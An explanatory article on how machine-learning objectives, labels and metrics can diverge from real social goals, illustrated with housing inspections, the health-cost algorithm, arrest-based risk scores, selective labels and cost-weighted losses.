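# Misalignment between optimisation objectives, performance metrics and real-world tasks in machine learning

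## From a social goal to a trained model

In machine learning, engineers collect records of past cases, and a program adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs match the recorded answers as closely as possible. Banks, hospitals, courts and city governments use such models to help decide whom to lend to, treat, release or inspect. These organisations want a real-world result, such as fewer deaths from infection, while the program improves a number computed from the records. The method is useful because the two often improve together, but the number can improve when the result does not. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, wrote that machine learning problem formulations are often "imperfect matches for the real-life tasks they are meant to solve".

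The problem occurs in predictive tools used by institutions, in recommendation feeds and in language models. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that over 60% of the US population lives where courts use risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. They describe similar tools for spotting sepsis in hospitals, predicting school dropout and allocating housing. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that every tool of this type should be presumed illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids a set of recurring flaws. Recommendation feeds choose the next video or post for a user, commonly by predicting clicks or viewing time. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to predict text, and developers then tune them towards answers that human raters prefer. The same terms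 can describe the problem in all three, and they are easiest to learn with an institutional tool as the example.

### One city and 1,000 flats

Suppose a city has 1,000 rented flats on its register and enough inspectors to visit 100 of them a month. The city wants fewer tenants hurt by bad wiring, gas leaks and rotten stairs. It trains a model on several years of tenants' complaints and uses the model to choose which flats to inspect.

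The *real-world task*, or social goal, is what the city wants the system to achieve for people, which here is fewer injuries. No database records the injuries that an inspection would prevent, so somebody has to pick a recorded quantity for the model to predict. That quantity is the *target variable*, or label, and in this city it is whether a complaint was filed. The complaint is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of an important one that nobody has measured. *Problem formulation* is the set of choices that turn the task into something a model can predict. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, watched a corporate data science team make such choices for six months and found that the team kept renegotiating them, seldom with explicit ethical considerations in mind.

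A *loss function* measures how badly each prediction fits its label, and training lowers the average loss. The city uses a common loss function called cross-entropy. Engineers then judge the trained model by a *performance metric*. The city's metric is ranking accuracy, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen flat with a complaint a higher score than a randomly chosen flat without one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A *decision rule* then turns the scores into action, in this case by sending inspectors to the 100 flats with the highest scores. The inspections then affect people through repairs, avoided injuries and any other consequences of the visits.

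### Training lowers an average

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the standard recipe under the name empirical risk minimisation. Write $x_i$ for what the city knew about flat $i$ (its age, its owner, earlier permits) and $y_i$ for the label, 1 if a complaint came in and 0 if not. The model $f_\theta$ turns $x_i$ into a predicted probability of a complaint, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers, or parameters. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss $\ell$ over the $n$ records:

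$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

In practice the program picks a record at random, works out which small change to $\theta$ would lower the loss on it, makes that change, and repeats this a great many times. For a predicted probability $p$, cross-entropy is

$$\ell(p, y) = -\,y\log p \;-\; (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

For a tenant who complained, the loss is about 0.22 if the model had put the chance of a complaint at 0.8, and about 2.30 if it had put it at 0.1. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Engineers use smoother formulas such as cross-entropy instead of counting wrong answers because, according to the textbook, minimising that count directly is computationally intractable even for simple linear models. They hope that a low loss will bring few errors.

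The model gives the same probability $p$ to all flats that look identical in the records. If a fraction $q$ of these flats drew complaints, their average loss is $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p=q$. The best possible model therefore outputs the rate of complaints among similar flats. More data and a larger model bring the output closer to that rate, even if the rate of hazards is different.

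Averaging also matters because every record has weight $1/n$, so a group of flats counts in proportion to its share of the records. Suppose 5% of the records come from basement flats. A change to the parameters that lowers the loss by 0.02 on all other flats and raises it by 0.30 on basement flats still lowers the average by 0.019 − 0.015 = 0.004, so it counts as an improvement in training. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that once a model has reached the minimum average loss, any alternative with different losses across groups must be worse for at least one of them. If some group did better and none did worse, the average would fall below the minimum, which is impossible. A city that wants a lower loss on basement flats than the average-minimising model gives must accept a higher loss for some other group, or find better data or a better family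 of models.

Engineers also check that the average loss stays low for flats outside the training records, usually by testing the model on records held back from training. In the textbook's terms, the generalisation gap is the difference between the average loss on the training records and the expected loss on new cases. A small gap means that the city's model will predict new complaints about as well as old ones, but the calculation does not include injuries.

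### What can go wrong at each link

| Link | The city's choice | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world task | Fewer injuries in rented flats | The city may never settle how to weigh many small injuries against a few deaths. |
| Target variable | "A complaint was filed" | Tenants in dangerous flats may keep quiet. |
| Loss function | Average cross-entropy | Missing a complaint about a gas leak costs no more than missing one about a dripping tap. |
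| Performance metric | Ranking accuracy over all flats | The score may rise because the model sorts the bottom 900 better, where no inspector will go. |
| Decision rule | Inspect the 100 highest | Inspectors may visit flats whose landlords were about to make the repair anyway. |
| Effects on people | Repairs after a visit | A landlord may respond by raising the rent or putting the tenant out. |

An error near the top of the table can go unnoticed at every later link. Suppose 500 of the flats are in a poor district, where 20% are hazardous, and 500 are in a well-off district, where 10% are. Tenants report one in five hazards in the poor district and three in five in the well-off one, and every complaint is about a real hazard. The poor district then has 100 hazards and 20 complaints, while the well-off district has 50 hazards and 30 complaints.

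A model whose only input is the district, and which minimises its loss perfectly, predicts a 4% chance of a complaint in the poor district and 6% in the well-off one. All 100 inspections therefore go to the well-off district, where they find about 10 hazards. Inspecting addresses at random would find 15, and inspecting only the poor district would find 20. With ties counted as half, the model's ranking accuracy is 0.55 on complaints, which is better than chance, but 0.40 on hazards, which is worse. The city would see only the 0.55, because its test records are also complaints. Passi and Barocas argue more generally that when the same process mislabels the training and test data, the test cannot reveal the model's mistakes.

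A threefold gap in reporting is plausible. Such gaps are hard to measure from the number of calls alone, because a neighbourhood with few calls may have few problems or few people who report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) addresses this by using duplicate reports. The first call about a fallen tree establishes that the problem exists, and the rate of later calls about the same tree shows how readily people there report. In New York's records on street trees, residents of downtown Manhattan reported at three times the rate of residents of Queens, after adjustment for the type of incident. The figure gives only a rough idea of what a housing department would face, because reporting a problem in a flat differs from reporting a fallen tree, and tenants may fear their landlords.

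Evidence on housing itself is weaker but supports the same conclusion. In *Equity in 311 Reporting*, Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017) used the physical features of New York apartment buildings to predict which would have heating or hot water violations, and compared the predictions with calls to 311, the city's complaint line. In 19,317 buildings, 13.8% of the sample, the model predicted a violation but nobody had called. Neighbourhoods that under-reported had higher unemployment, more minority residents and more people with limited English. Many of the 19,317 are probably false alarms, because the model was right about 75% of the time and only about 5% of buildings had received such a violation in the earlier years used for training.

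Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, had a more reliable benchmark in about a million New York inspection results, from which they removed those prompted by complaints. Predictions from a model trained on both complaints and inspections correlated 5.3 times as strongly with inspectors' ratings as those from a model trained on complaints alone.

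Some cities have avoided the complaint label. San Jose's model, described in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020), predicts whether an inspector would find a serious violation. Robb, de Jong and colleagues trained a model on inspections that the city of Chelsea, Massachusetts, had initiated itself. They estimated in *Saving Lives, Time, and Money* (2021) that following the model could make visits 1.8 times as likely to find a health-threatening violation.

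### Three failures that look alike from outside

If a staircase collapses and injures the tenant of a flat the model had ranked 800th, the remedy depends on which of three things happened.

The model may simply be bad at predicting complaints. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that deployed AI systems often do not work, and that debates about their values tend to skip the prior question of whether they do. According to The Lab @ DC's *Can we predict housing code violations?*, inspectors in Washington, DC, visited 260 rental properties that a model had flagged in 2018 and found violations at 24% of them, compared with 50% in the agency's random inspections. The agency did not adopt the model. However, the inspectors saw only the outsides of the buildings, so if most of the violations were indoors, they may have missed ones the model had correctly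 predicted. The same team built a model of rat burrows that did well on test data but less well when The Lab @ DC sent the city's rodent inspectors to check.

Alternatively, the model may predict complaints very well when complaints are the wrong thing to predict. The two-district city has this problem, and YouTube may have had it too. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recount that Google took longer viewing as a sign of happier viewers. Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer there, says this rewarded conspiracy theories, since people who believe the rest of the media is lying keep watching. Thomas and Uminsky treat such cases as instances of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

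The remaining possibility is that the people in charge never wanted fewer injuries. If city hall mainly wants fewer phone calls, a model that predicts complaints is the right tool. Passi and Barocas discuss a real practice like this in American college admissions. A university takes a $20,000 scholarship that would cover one poor student's tuition and splits it into four $5,000 discounts for richer applicants, who each pay the remaining $15,000, bringing in an extra $240,000 over four years. A model that predicts which applicants a discount will sway works as intended, and the poor student loses the place because of the goal the university chose.

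In *The Means of Prediction*, the economist Maximilian Kasy argues that the central issue is which objectives AI systems are built to optimise and who controls those objectives. Autor (2026), reviewing the book, repeats its example of Facebook, whose algorithms maximise engagement and profit, as the company designed them to do. On this view, the resulting harm comes from a conflict of interest rather than an engineering mistake in specifying the objective.

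Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use an example to distinguish a mistaken objective from a self-serving one. A developer, Mark, has a feed that maximises engagement and also increases political polarisation. In one version Mark is dismayed when he finds out, and in the other he changes nothing. The code, data and harm are the same in both. Korinek and Balwit class the first case as a failure of direct alignment, because the system does not serve its operator's own goals. In the second case, the system serves Mark's goals but fails at social alignment, which covers everyone the system affects.

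No audit of the model could tell the two Marks apart. The evidence is what the operator knew and did afterwards, which is often ambiguous because people in a company or city hall want different things. The answer can also change over time. A housing department that uses complaints as its label because it has nothing better is making a mistake, but this becomes a choice if it keeps the label for years after learning who doesn't complain. Engineers can correct the mistake with a better label, while Korinek and Balwit look to laws, social norms and market pressure to change the operator's choice.

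## Choosing what the model predicts

Replacing a bad label with a better one is often difficult, because the people building a model may have several imperfect labels to choose from and little data on any of them. Passi and Barocas observed this problem at a company they call CarCorp, which sells car dealers the details of people with poor credit who want a loan. A manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. Staff agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance, so they first planned to predict which applicants each dealer would approve, but few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp. The team instead tried to predict whether a person's credit score was above 500, because market research suggested that dealers were much more likely to approve people with scores above that level.

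CarCorp had credit scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and the scores came as ranges. One common range, 476 to 525, included people on both sides of the cutoff. The models did little better than chance at separating the two groups, and the company halted the project.

The two formulations would have treated applicants differently. Under the first, someone with a score of 480 could still reach the dealer most likely to accept them, but the model would have copied the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices. The second would have excluded that person, though it might also have sent dealers some applicants they would previously have turned away. Passi and Barocas do not think either is clearly fairer. The staff chose between them based on data, cost and business needs.

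### Constructs and measurements

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to machine learning. It calls the unobservable thing a *construct* and the procedure that turns it into numbers an *operationalisation*. For the city in the previous section, the construct is how dangerous a flat is, and the operationalisation is recording whether a tenant complained.

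A good measurement must be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when the construct has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience. A formula based on pupils' test results rated his effectiveness at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. A reliable measurement can still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is how well a measurement captures the intended concept, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. The table applies them to the city's complaints.

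| Aspect of validity | Question | Applied to complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measurements look plausible? | Flats with many complaints usually do have something wrong with them. |
| Content | Does the measure cover the construct and nothing else? | Complaints also depend on whether tenants dare to call. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same thing? | The city could compare complaints with the results of random inspections. |
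| Discriminant | Does it pick up a different construct? | Complaints may follow tenants' command of English more closely than the state of the wiring. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Flats with complaints should have more fires later. |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what people already have good reason to believe? | Flats with very old wiring should come out as more dangerous. |
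| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Tenants may stop calling if inspections lead to evictions. |

The usual test on held-out data does not address any of these questions. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree, so the answers support an overall judgement rather than a pass-or-fail result.

### The health-cost algorithm

The best-documented case of a misleading label comes from American hospitals. Many run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

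The hospitals assumed that the patients with the greatest health needs would benefit most from the programme. The developer used a patient's total medical costs in the following year as the label for need. The software took in insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically, and doctors received a prompt to consider those above the 55th.

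Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They compared patients with equal scores, since the hospital would treat these patients alike. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia than White patients with the same score.

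The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, so an audit that looked only at cost would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, even though everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients had more trouble getting transport or time off work, and that mistrust and doctors' behaviour also reduced the care Black patients received.

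To estimate how many more places Black patients would receive without the health gap, the researchers simulated a different selection. They repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, with the same method and different labels. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

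| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share, to 26.7%, but captured less of the spending. This is still well below the simulation's 46.5%, which relied on illnesses recorded in the year that the score was meant to predict. No model could have known these in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a hospital could gain by changing the label.

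Doctors made the final decisions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health from the same score bands.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients with equal scores. The manufacturer then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to change the label to an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

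### Why better predictions do not help

A simple model shows why accuracy could not have solved the problem. Let $N$ be the cost of the care a person needs, in thousands of dollars a year, and let $A$ be the fraction of that care the person receives. The recorded cost is

$$C = N \times A.$$

Suppose a patient's healthcare cost is $C = AN$, where $A$ is their access to care and $N$ is their need. If a programme uses a perfect cost predictor and admits everyone whose predicted cost is above a cut-off $c$, it admits people whose need is above $c/A$. People with less access to care must therefore be sicker to get in.

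Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, whose needs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The first group receives all the care it needs ($A = 1$) and the second receives three-quarters ($A = 0.75$). The programme has 600 places, which a cut-off of $c = 6$ exactly fills. It admits the 400 people in the first group with needs above 6 and the 200 people in the second group with needs above 8. Ranking by need would have admitted 300 from each. Someone in the second group with a need of 7.5 has a recorded cost of about 5.6 and is not admitted, while someone in the first group with a need of 6.1 is.

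At any given score, people in the second group need a third more care than those in the first. The hospital audit found a gap of this kind. At the cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions. If illness counts measured need exactly, this would mean Black patients received about 79% as much care for the same need.

The predictions in this example contain no errors, so more data or a larger model would not change the result. A less accurate model could do better if its inputs revealed each person's need but nothing about access. It would predict the average cost for each level of need, $0.875N$, and be wrong about almost everyone's cost, but it would rank everyone correctly by need and admit 300 people from each group. Leaving out race or group membership is seldom enough to remove information about access, because past spending and other inputs also carry it. *Risk scores, label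 bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studies, in the same health-cost case, how the choice of inputs affects which patients a score identifies.

### Arrests in place of crimes

Courts have a similar problem when they want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, because nobody records all crimes. COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. If 20% of the people in each of two districts offend, and the police arrest half of the offenders in one district and a quarter in the other, the arrest rates are 10% and 5%. A perfect predictor of arrest would rate people in the first district as twice as risky. People under closer police attention may therefore lose their liberty, whereas in the health case people with less recorded care lost help they needed. The example understates the problem with arrest records,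 since it leaves out wrongful arrests and the possibility that police will use a model to decide where to patrol and then make more arrests there.

Obermeyer and colleagues could check cost against blood tests, but researchers have no comparable measure of crime. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing COMPAS with other risk scores can give false reassurance, because those scores often rely on arrests too and would share the same error.

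Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, examined how well COMPAS scores predict things other than re-arrest. In data from Broward County, Florida, their ranking accuracy was 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. Some overlap is natural because age is a strong predictor of re-arrest, but the figures leave it unclear how much the score adds to a defendant's age. Where no better measure exists, Liu and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation under different plausible assumptions about how the proxy relates to the real target. For example, a conclusion that holds even if arrest rates differ greatly is more trustworthy than one that holds only if policing is equal.

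### Outcomes that nobody observes

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a judge who detains a defendant never finds out what that person would have done if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. In the notation of *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), the records contain

$$Y = Z\,Y^*,$$

where $Y^*$ is the outcome of interest and $Z$ is 1 if somebody observed it and 0 if not. If $Y^*$ is 1 for a repaid loan, a zero in the records may mean that the borrower defaulted or that the bank never made the loan.

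After a cardiac arrest, many patients are in a coma, and doctors have to judge whether they could wake up. When the prospects look poor, families often choose to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody can find out whether the judgement was right. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) covers 2,676 patients who were in a coma after cardiac arrest, of whom 1,650, or 61.7%, died after doctors withdrew life support. Without further assumptions, anywhere from none to all of those 1,650 could have recovered, so the overall recovery rate is uncertain by 61.7 percentage points.

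Medical researchers commonly assume that the doctors were right and label these patients as unable to recover. A model trained on such labels will learn to repeat any mistakes the doctors made. If other doctors act on its predictions, more patients will die without anyone learning whether they could have recovered. Schoeffer and colleagues tried ten ways of handling the missing labels, some of which used the opinions of 38 international experts. The resulting models performed similarly on patients whose outcomes were known. But for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance above 10%, and ordinary testing could not show which was right. A follow-up study, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), considers how to evaluate predictions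 for these patients using experts' judgements of what would have happened, though nobody can check those judgements against real outcomes either.

Even when every outcome is recorded, the outcomes may have occurred under different conditions from those that matter for a decision. In the mid-1990s, a neural network trained on records from hospitals around Pittsburgh linked asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The link was real, because hospitals treated asthmatics so aggressively that fewer of them died. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, explains that a doctor allocating beds needs to know the risk each patient would face if everyone received the same treatment. Suppose asthmatics with pneumonia have a 20% risk of dying with ordinary care and a 5% risk with intensive care, while other patients have a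 10% risk with ordinary care. A model trained on past cases could correctly predict 5% and 10%, and a hospital that used these figures to allocate beds would put the asthmatics last.

Tal calls this mismatch *target specification bias* and argues that better data tends to make it more pronounced. More complete records would only make the estimate of the 5% more precise. Tal draws a remedy from metrology, the science of measurement. Metrologists judge a clock or thermometer against a model of how it would behave without outside disturbances. A hospital would similarly need to estimate what would happen under equal treatment, using medical knowledge beyond what is in the records.

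### Recent audits and their effects

Researchers have begun to build tests that developers could run on a label before deploying a model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) applies a method called AEquity to the three labels from the health-cost study. AEquity could identify the least biased label using a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, so a hospital could compare labels before paying for a full model.

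Coston proposes a test of whether a model predicts its intended outcome better than one it should not be predicting, such as race. The analyst adjusts the model's scores to fit each outcome separately and then compares the losses. Coston applied the test to a model that a law school might use, trained to predict above-median first-year grades from admission test scores and college grades. The model's ranking accuracy was 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.89 for whether the student was white. The model failed the test for race, as did a version trained to hide race.

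The failures are weaker evidence than they look because 93% of the students in the data were white. A model that gave every student a 93% chance of being white would have an average cross-entropy of about 0.25, while one that gave every student a 50% chance of above-median grades would have 0.69. A useless model could therefore appear to predict race better than grades. Ranking accuracy does not depend on how common an outcome is, so the gap between 0.63 and 0.89 is more convincing. Coston also treats a failed test as inconclusive and as a reason to re-examine the choice of label.

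There is little evidence that such audits have changed the labels in deployed tools. The health-cost case came close to such a change. In October 2019, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group to show that its Impact Pro software did not discriminate or to stop using it, Government Technology reported. The company replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost", which the study had never disputed. Its subsidiary Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems also use many other kinds of data to select patients, according to Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. Obermeyer and colleagues said they hoped to roll out the new label in a future version. In 2023, Wang and colleagues still listed healthcare costs as the tool's target, but their source was the 2019 study.

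Other institutions have stopped using their tools altogether. St George's Medical School in London abandoned an admissions algorithm that had learned, from past decisions, to screen out women and racial minorities. Oregon withdrew a tool for choosing which families to investigate for child maltreatment after researchers criticised a similar one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for racial bias. The Allegheny tool predicts foster-care placements and repeated referrals, both of which depend partly on officials' decisions.

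### When is a proxy good enough?

Every label has some flaw, so a flaw alone is a poor reason to reject a model. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats measurement bias as inevitable, and Passi and Barocas describe translations from goals into data as "always imperfect and partial". The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Patients need to see a doctor to be diagnosed, so the count probably misses more illness among people with less access to care. If so, the true gap in the health-cost study was larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues measured.

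A proxy can be inaccurate and still rank people correctly. If recorded costs are used to rank people by the care they need, and everyone receives three-quarters of that care, every cost will be too low by a quarter but the ranking will be exactly right. The proxy causes trouble when its error differs between people competing for the same places. Even a small error can then exclude members of one group if it falls mainly on them.

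The right prediction target also depends on what the score is for. A hospital planning next year's budget should predict cost, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice for a programme partly meant to save money. An insurer's payments depend on the level of the prediction as well as the ranking, so even the same error in everyone's prediction would affect them. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* addresses unequal spending by setting fairer spending targets for the payment formula, instead of accepting past spending as the right amount.

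To find out whether a proxy's errors fall unevenly across groups, an auditor must have a second measure of need. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before deployment, requires that this measure not depend on the training label or the data used to build it, that a clinician be able to defend it as a measure of need, and that it come from outside the model's own data pipeline. By this standard, the blood tests in the health-cost study were a stronger check than the illness counts, because the software already used diagnoses as inputs. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) suggests also checking whether the proposed label predicts other outcomes related to the goal. Developers can also train models on several defensible labels, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. The choice of label matters little if the models select much the same people, but if one model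 selects nearly twice as many Black patients as another, the developer needs a good reason for choosing between them.

Sometimes no suitable second measure exists. *RISED* then uses the fairness check only as information, so the result does not automatically stop deployment. Wang and colleagues favour a presumption against such tools, which is safer when a mistake is irreversible but can also keep a useful tool from patients whose doctors would do worse without it. For comatose patients, Schoeffer and colleagues recommend predicting something else that would still help doctors decide and whose true value could eventually be known.

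## Writing the goal into the loss function

Suppose a hospital wants software to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and every X-ray in its records has a correct diagnosis. The hospital must still decide how much each kind of mistake should count. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary follow-up, but a missed case may lead to a death. The hospital considers a missed case 99 times as bad, and ordinary cross-entropy does not take that ratio into account.

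Accuracy, the share of X-rays that the model classifies correctly, also gives equal weight to a missed case of pneumonia and a false alarm. When 0.3% of X-rays show pneumonia, a model that never reported the disease would be 99.7% accurate.

### Why training needs a substitute for accuracy

Most small changes that training makes to a model leave its accuracy the same. Suppose a model gives a patient with pneumonia a 30% chance of having it, and classifies everyone below 50% as healthy. A change that raises the 30% to 31% is an improvement, but the patient still counts as one error. Cross-entropy for this patient falls from 1.20 to 1.17, so the training program can use it to detect the improvement. Cross-entropy is a *surrogate loss*, a formula that engineers minimise in place of the error count.

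Minimising a surrogate does not always minimise errors. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when it does. In their setting the model gives each patient a score $\alpha$, and a positive score means a diagnosis of pneumonia. The loss is $\phi(\alpha)$ for a sick patient and $\phi(-\alpha)$ for a healthy one. If a fraction $q$ of the patients with identical X-rays are sick, their average loss is

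$$q\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-q)\,\phi(-\alpha).$$

The surrogate is *classification-calibrated* if only scores with the correct sign can bring this average to its lowest value. The correct sign is positive when $q$ is above one half and negative when it is below. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex loss, whose curve never bends downwards, is classification-calibrated if and only if the curve has a single well-defined slope at zero and that slope is negative, as it is for cross-entropy.

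One of their examples fails because its curve, which equals $e^{-2\alpha}$ for negative scores and $e^{-\alpha}$ for positive ones, has a kink at zero. For any $q$ between one third and two thirds, the average loss is lowest at a score of zero. Even a perfectly trained model would therefore give the same score to patients with a 40% chance of pneumonia and patients with a 60% chance.

For losses that pass the test, the same paper gives an upper limit on how many extra errors an imperfectly trained model can make. For cross-entropy, this implies that a model whose average loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible has an error rate at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ above the best possible. A gap of 0.005 in the loss allows up to 10 percentage points of extra errors, and the gap must shrink to 0.00005 to guarantee no more than one point. Both gaps are measured from the best of all possible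 models, so if engineers restrict themselves to a simple family, the member with the lowest cross-entropy may make more errors than another member.

A surrogate that is good enough for accuracy can still be useless to a hospital for which some errors are worse than others. The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-\alpha)$, passes the test, but the score that minimises its expected value is 1 for every patient whose chance of pneumonia is above one half and −1 for every patient below. A patient with a 2% chance and one with a 0.02% chance both receive −1, although the hospital may want to treat only the first. Cross-entropy distinguishes the two patients because its best output is the true probability.

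### From costs to a threshold

With a probability for each patient, the hospital can bring in its costs after training. The rule, as Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states it, is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Let $q$ be the patient's probability of pneumonia, and let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed case 99. Treating such patients costs $1-q$ each on average, because that is the fraction who are healthy. Sending them home costs $99q$. Treatment is at least as good when

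$$1-q \le 99q, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q \ge \frac{1}{100}.$$

In general, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a missed case. Each cost is how much worse the mistake is than the right decision for the same patient. The hospital will treat many people who are probably healthy, and it should, because it considers a missed case much worse than a false alarm.

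The threshold can vary from case to case. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing an honest one loses it $20 because the customer is annoyed. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, while approving an honest one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud reaches about 4%, but a $50 payment only once it reaches about 23%. The bank can use the same model for both payments and change only the threshold.

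All of this requires trustworthy probabilities. A 1% threshold works as intended only if about one in 100 of the patients given a 1% risk of pneumonia by the model has it. Statisticians call predictions with this property *calibrated*, a different concept from the calibration of a surrogate loss. Some models rank cases well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. For these, Elkan recommends finding the best threshold by experiment.

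### Putting the costs into training

Engineers often put the costs into the loss function instead. Weighted cross-entropy multiplies the loss on sick patients by $w_1$ and the loss on healthy ones by $w_2$:

$$\ell_w(p,y) = -\,w_1\,y\log p \;-\; w_2\,(1-y)\log(1-p).$$

For patients who share a true probability $q$, the average is $-w_1q\log p - w_2(1-q)\log(1-p)$. Its slope is zero when $w_1q/p = w_2(1-q)/(1-p)$, so the best output is

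$$p_w = \frac{w_1q}{w_1q + w_2(1-q)}.$$

With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, a true probability of 0.05 becomes $0.0495/(0.0495+0.0095)$, or about 0.84, and a true probability of 0.01 becomes 0.5. Treating everyone above 0.5 on the weighted model is therefore the same as treating everyone above 0.01 on an ordinary one. The weighted outputs are no longer probabilities, so a doctor who took 0.84 to mean an 84% chance of pneumonia would greatly overestimate the risk. Anyone who knows the weights can reverse the formula and recover the 5%.

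Changing the training data has the same effect. A theorem by Elkan implies that the hospital could keep only one in 99 of its healthy X-rays, train as usual and use a threshold of 0.5.

If learning were perfect, the choice between these methods would affect only where the threshold belongs. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2026) point out in *Weighting-Based Strategies for Classification* that $p_w$ rises whenever $q$ rises, so weighted and unweighted models would put patients in the same order. The two models would therefore score the same on any measure of ranking. Any difference in ranking has to come from limited data, a limited model or the course that training takes.

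### When weighting made the model worse

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested the belief that a training objective closer to the evaluation metric should improve performance. They call this the *aligned learning premise* and found it false in both applications they studied. Many engineers expect weighting to help because learning is imperfect. If a model cannot get everything right, it seems sensible to make training concentrate on the most serious mistakes. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) follows this reasoning when it weights training examples by their cost to bring the training objective closer to the evaluation metric.

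Their explanation divides the model's task into learning and choosing. Learning means finding patterns in the images that separate patients with different risks. Choosing means picking the number to output for patients the model cannot separate further. (This division is for analysis, and a network need not work in two steps.) The formula for $p_w$ shows that weighting gives the right choice. But the same loss also drives the learning, because each training step follows its slope. If separating two groups of patients would barely lower the weighted loss, training pushes the model only weakly towards separating them.

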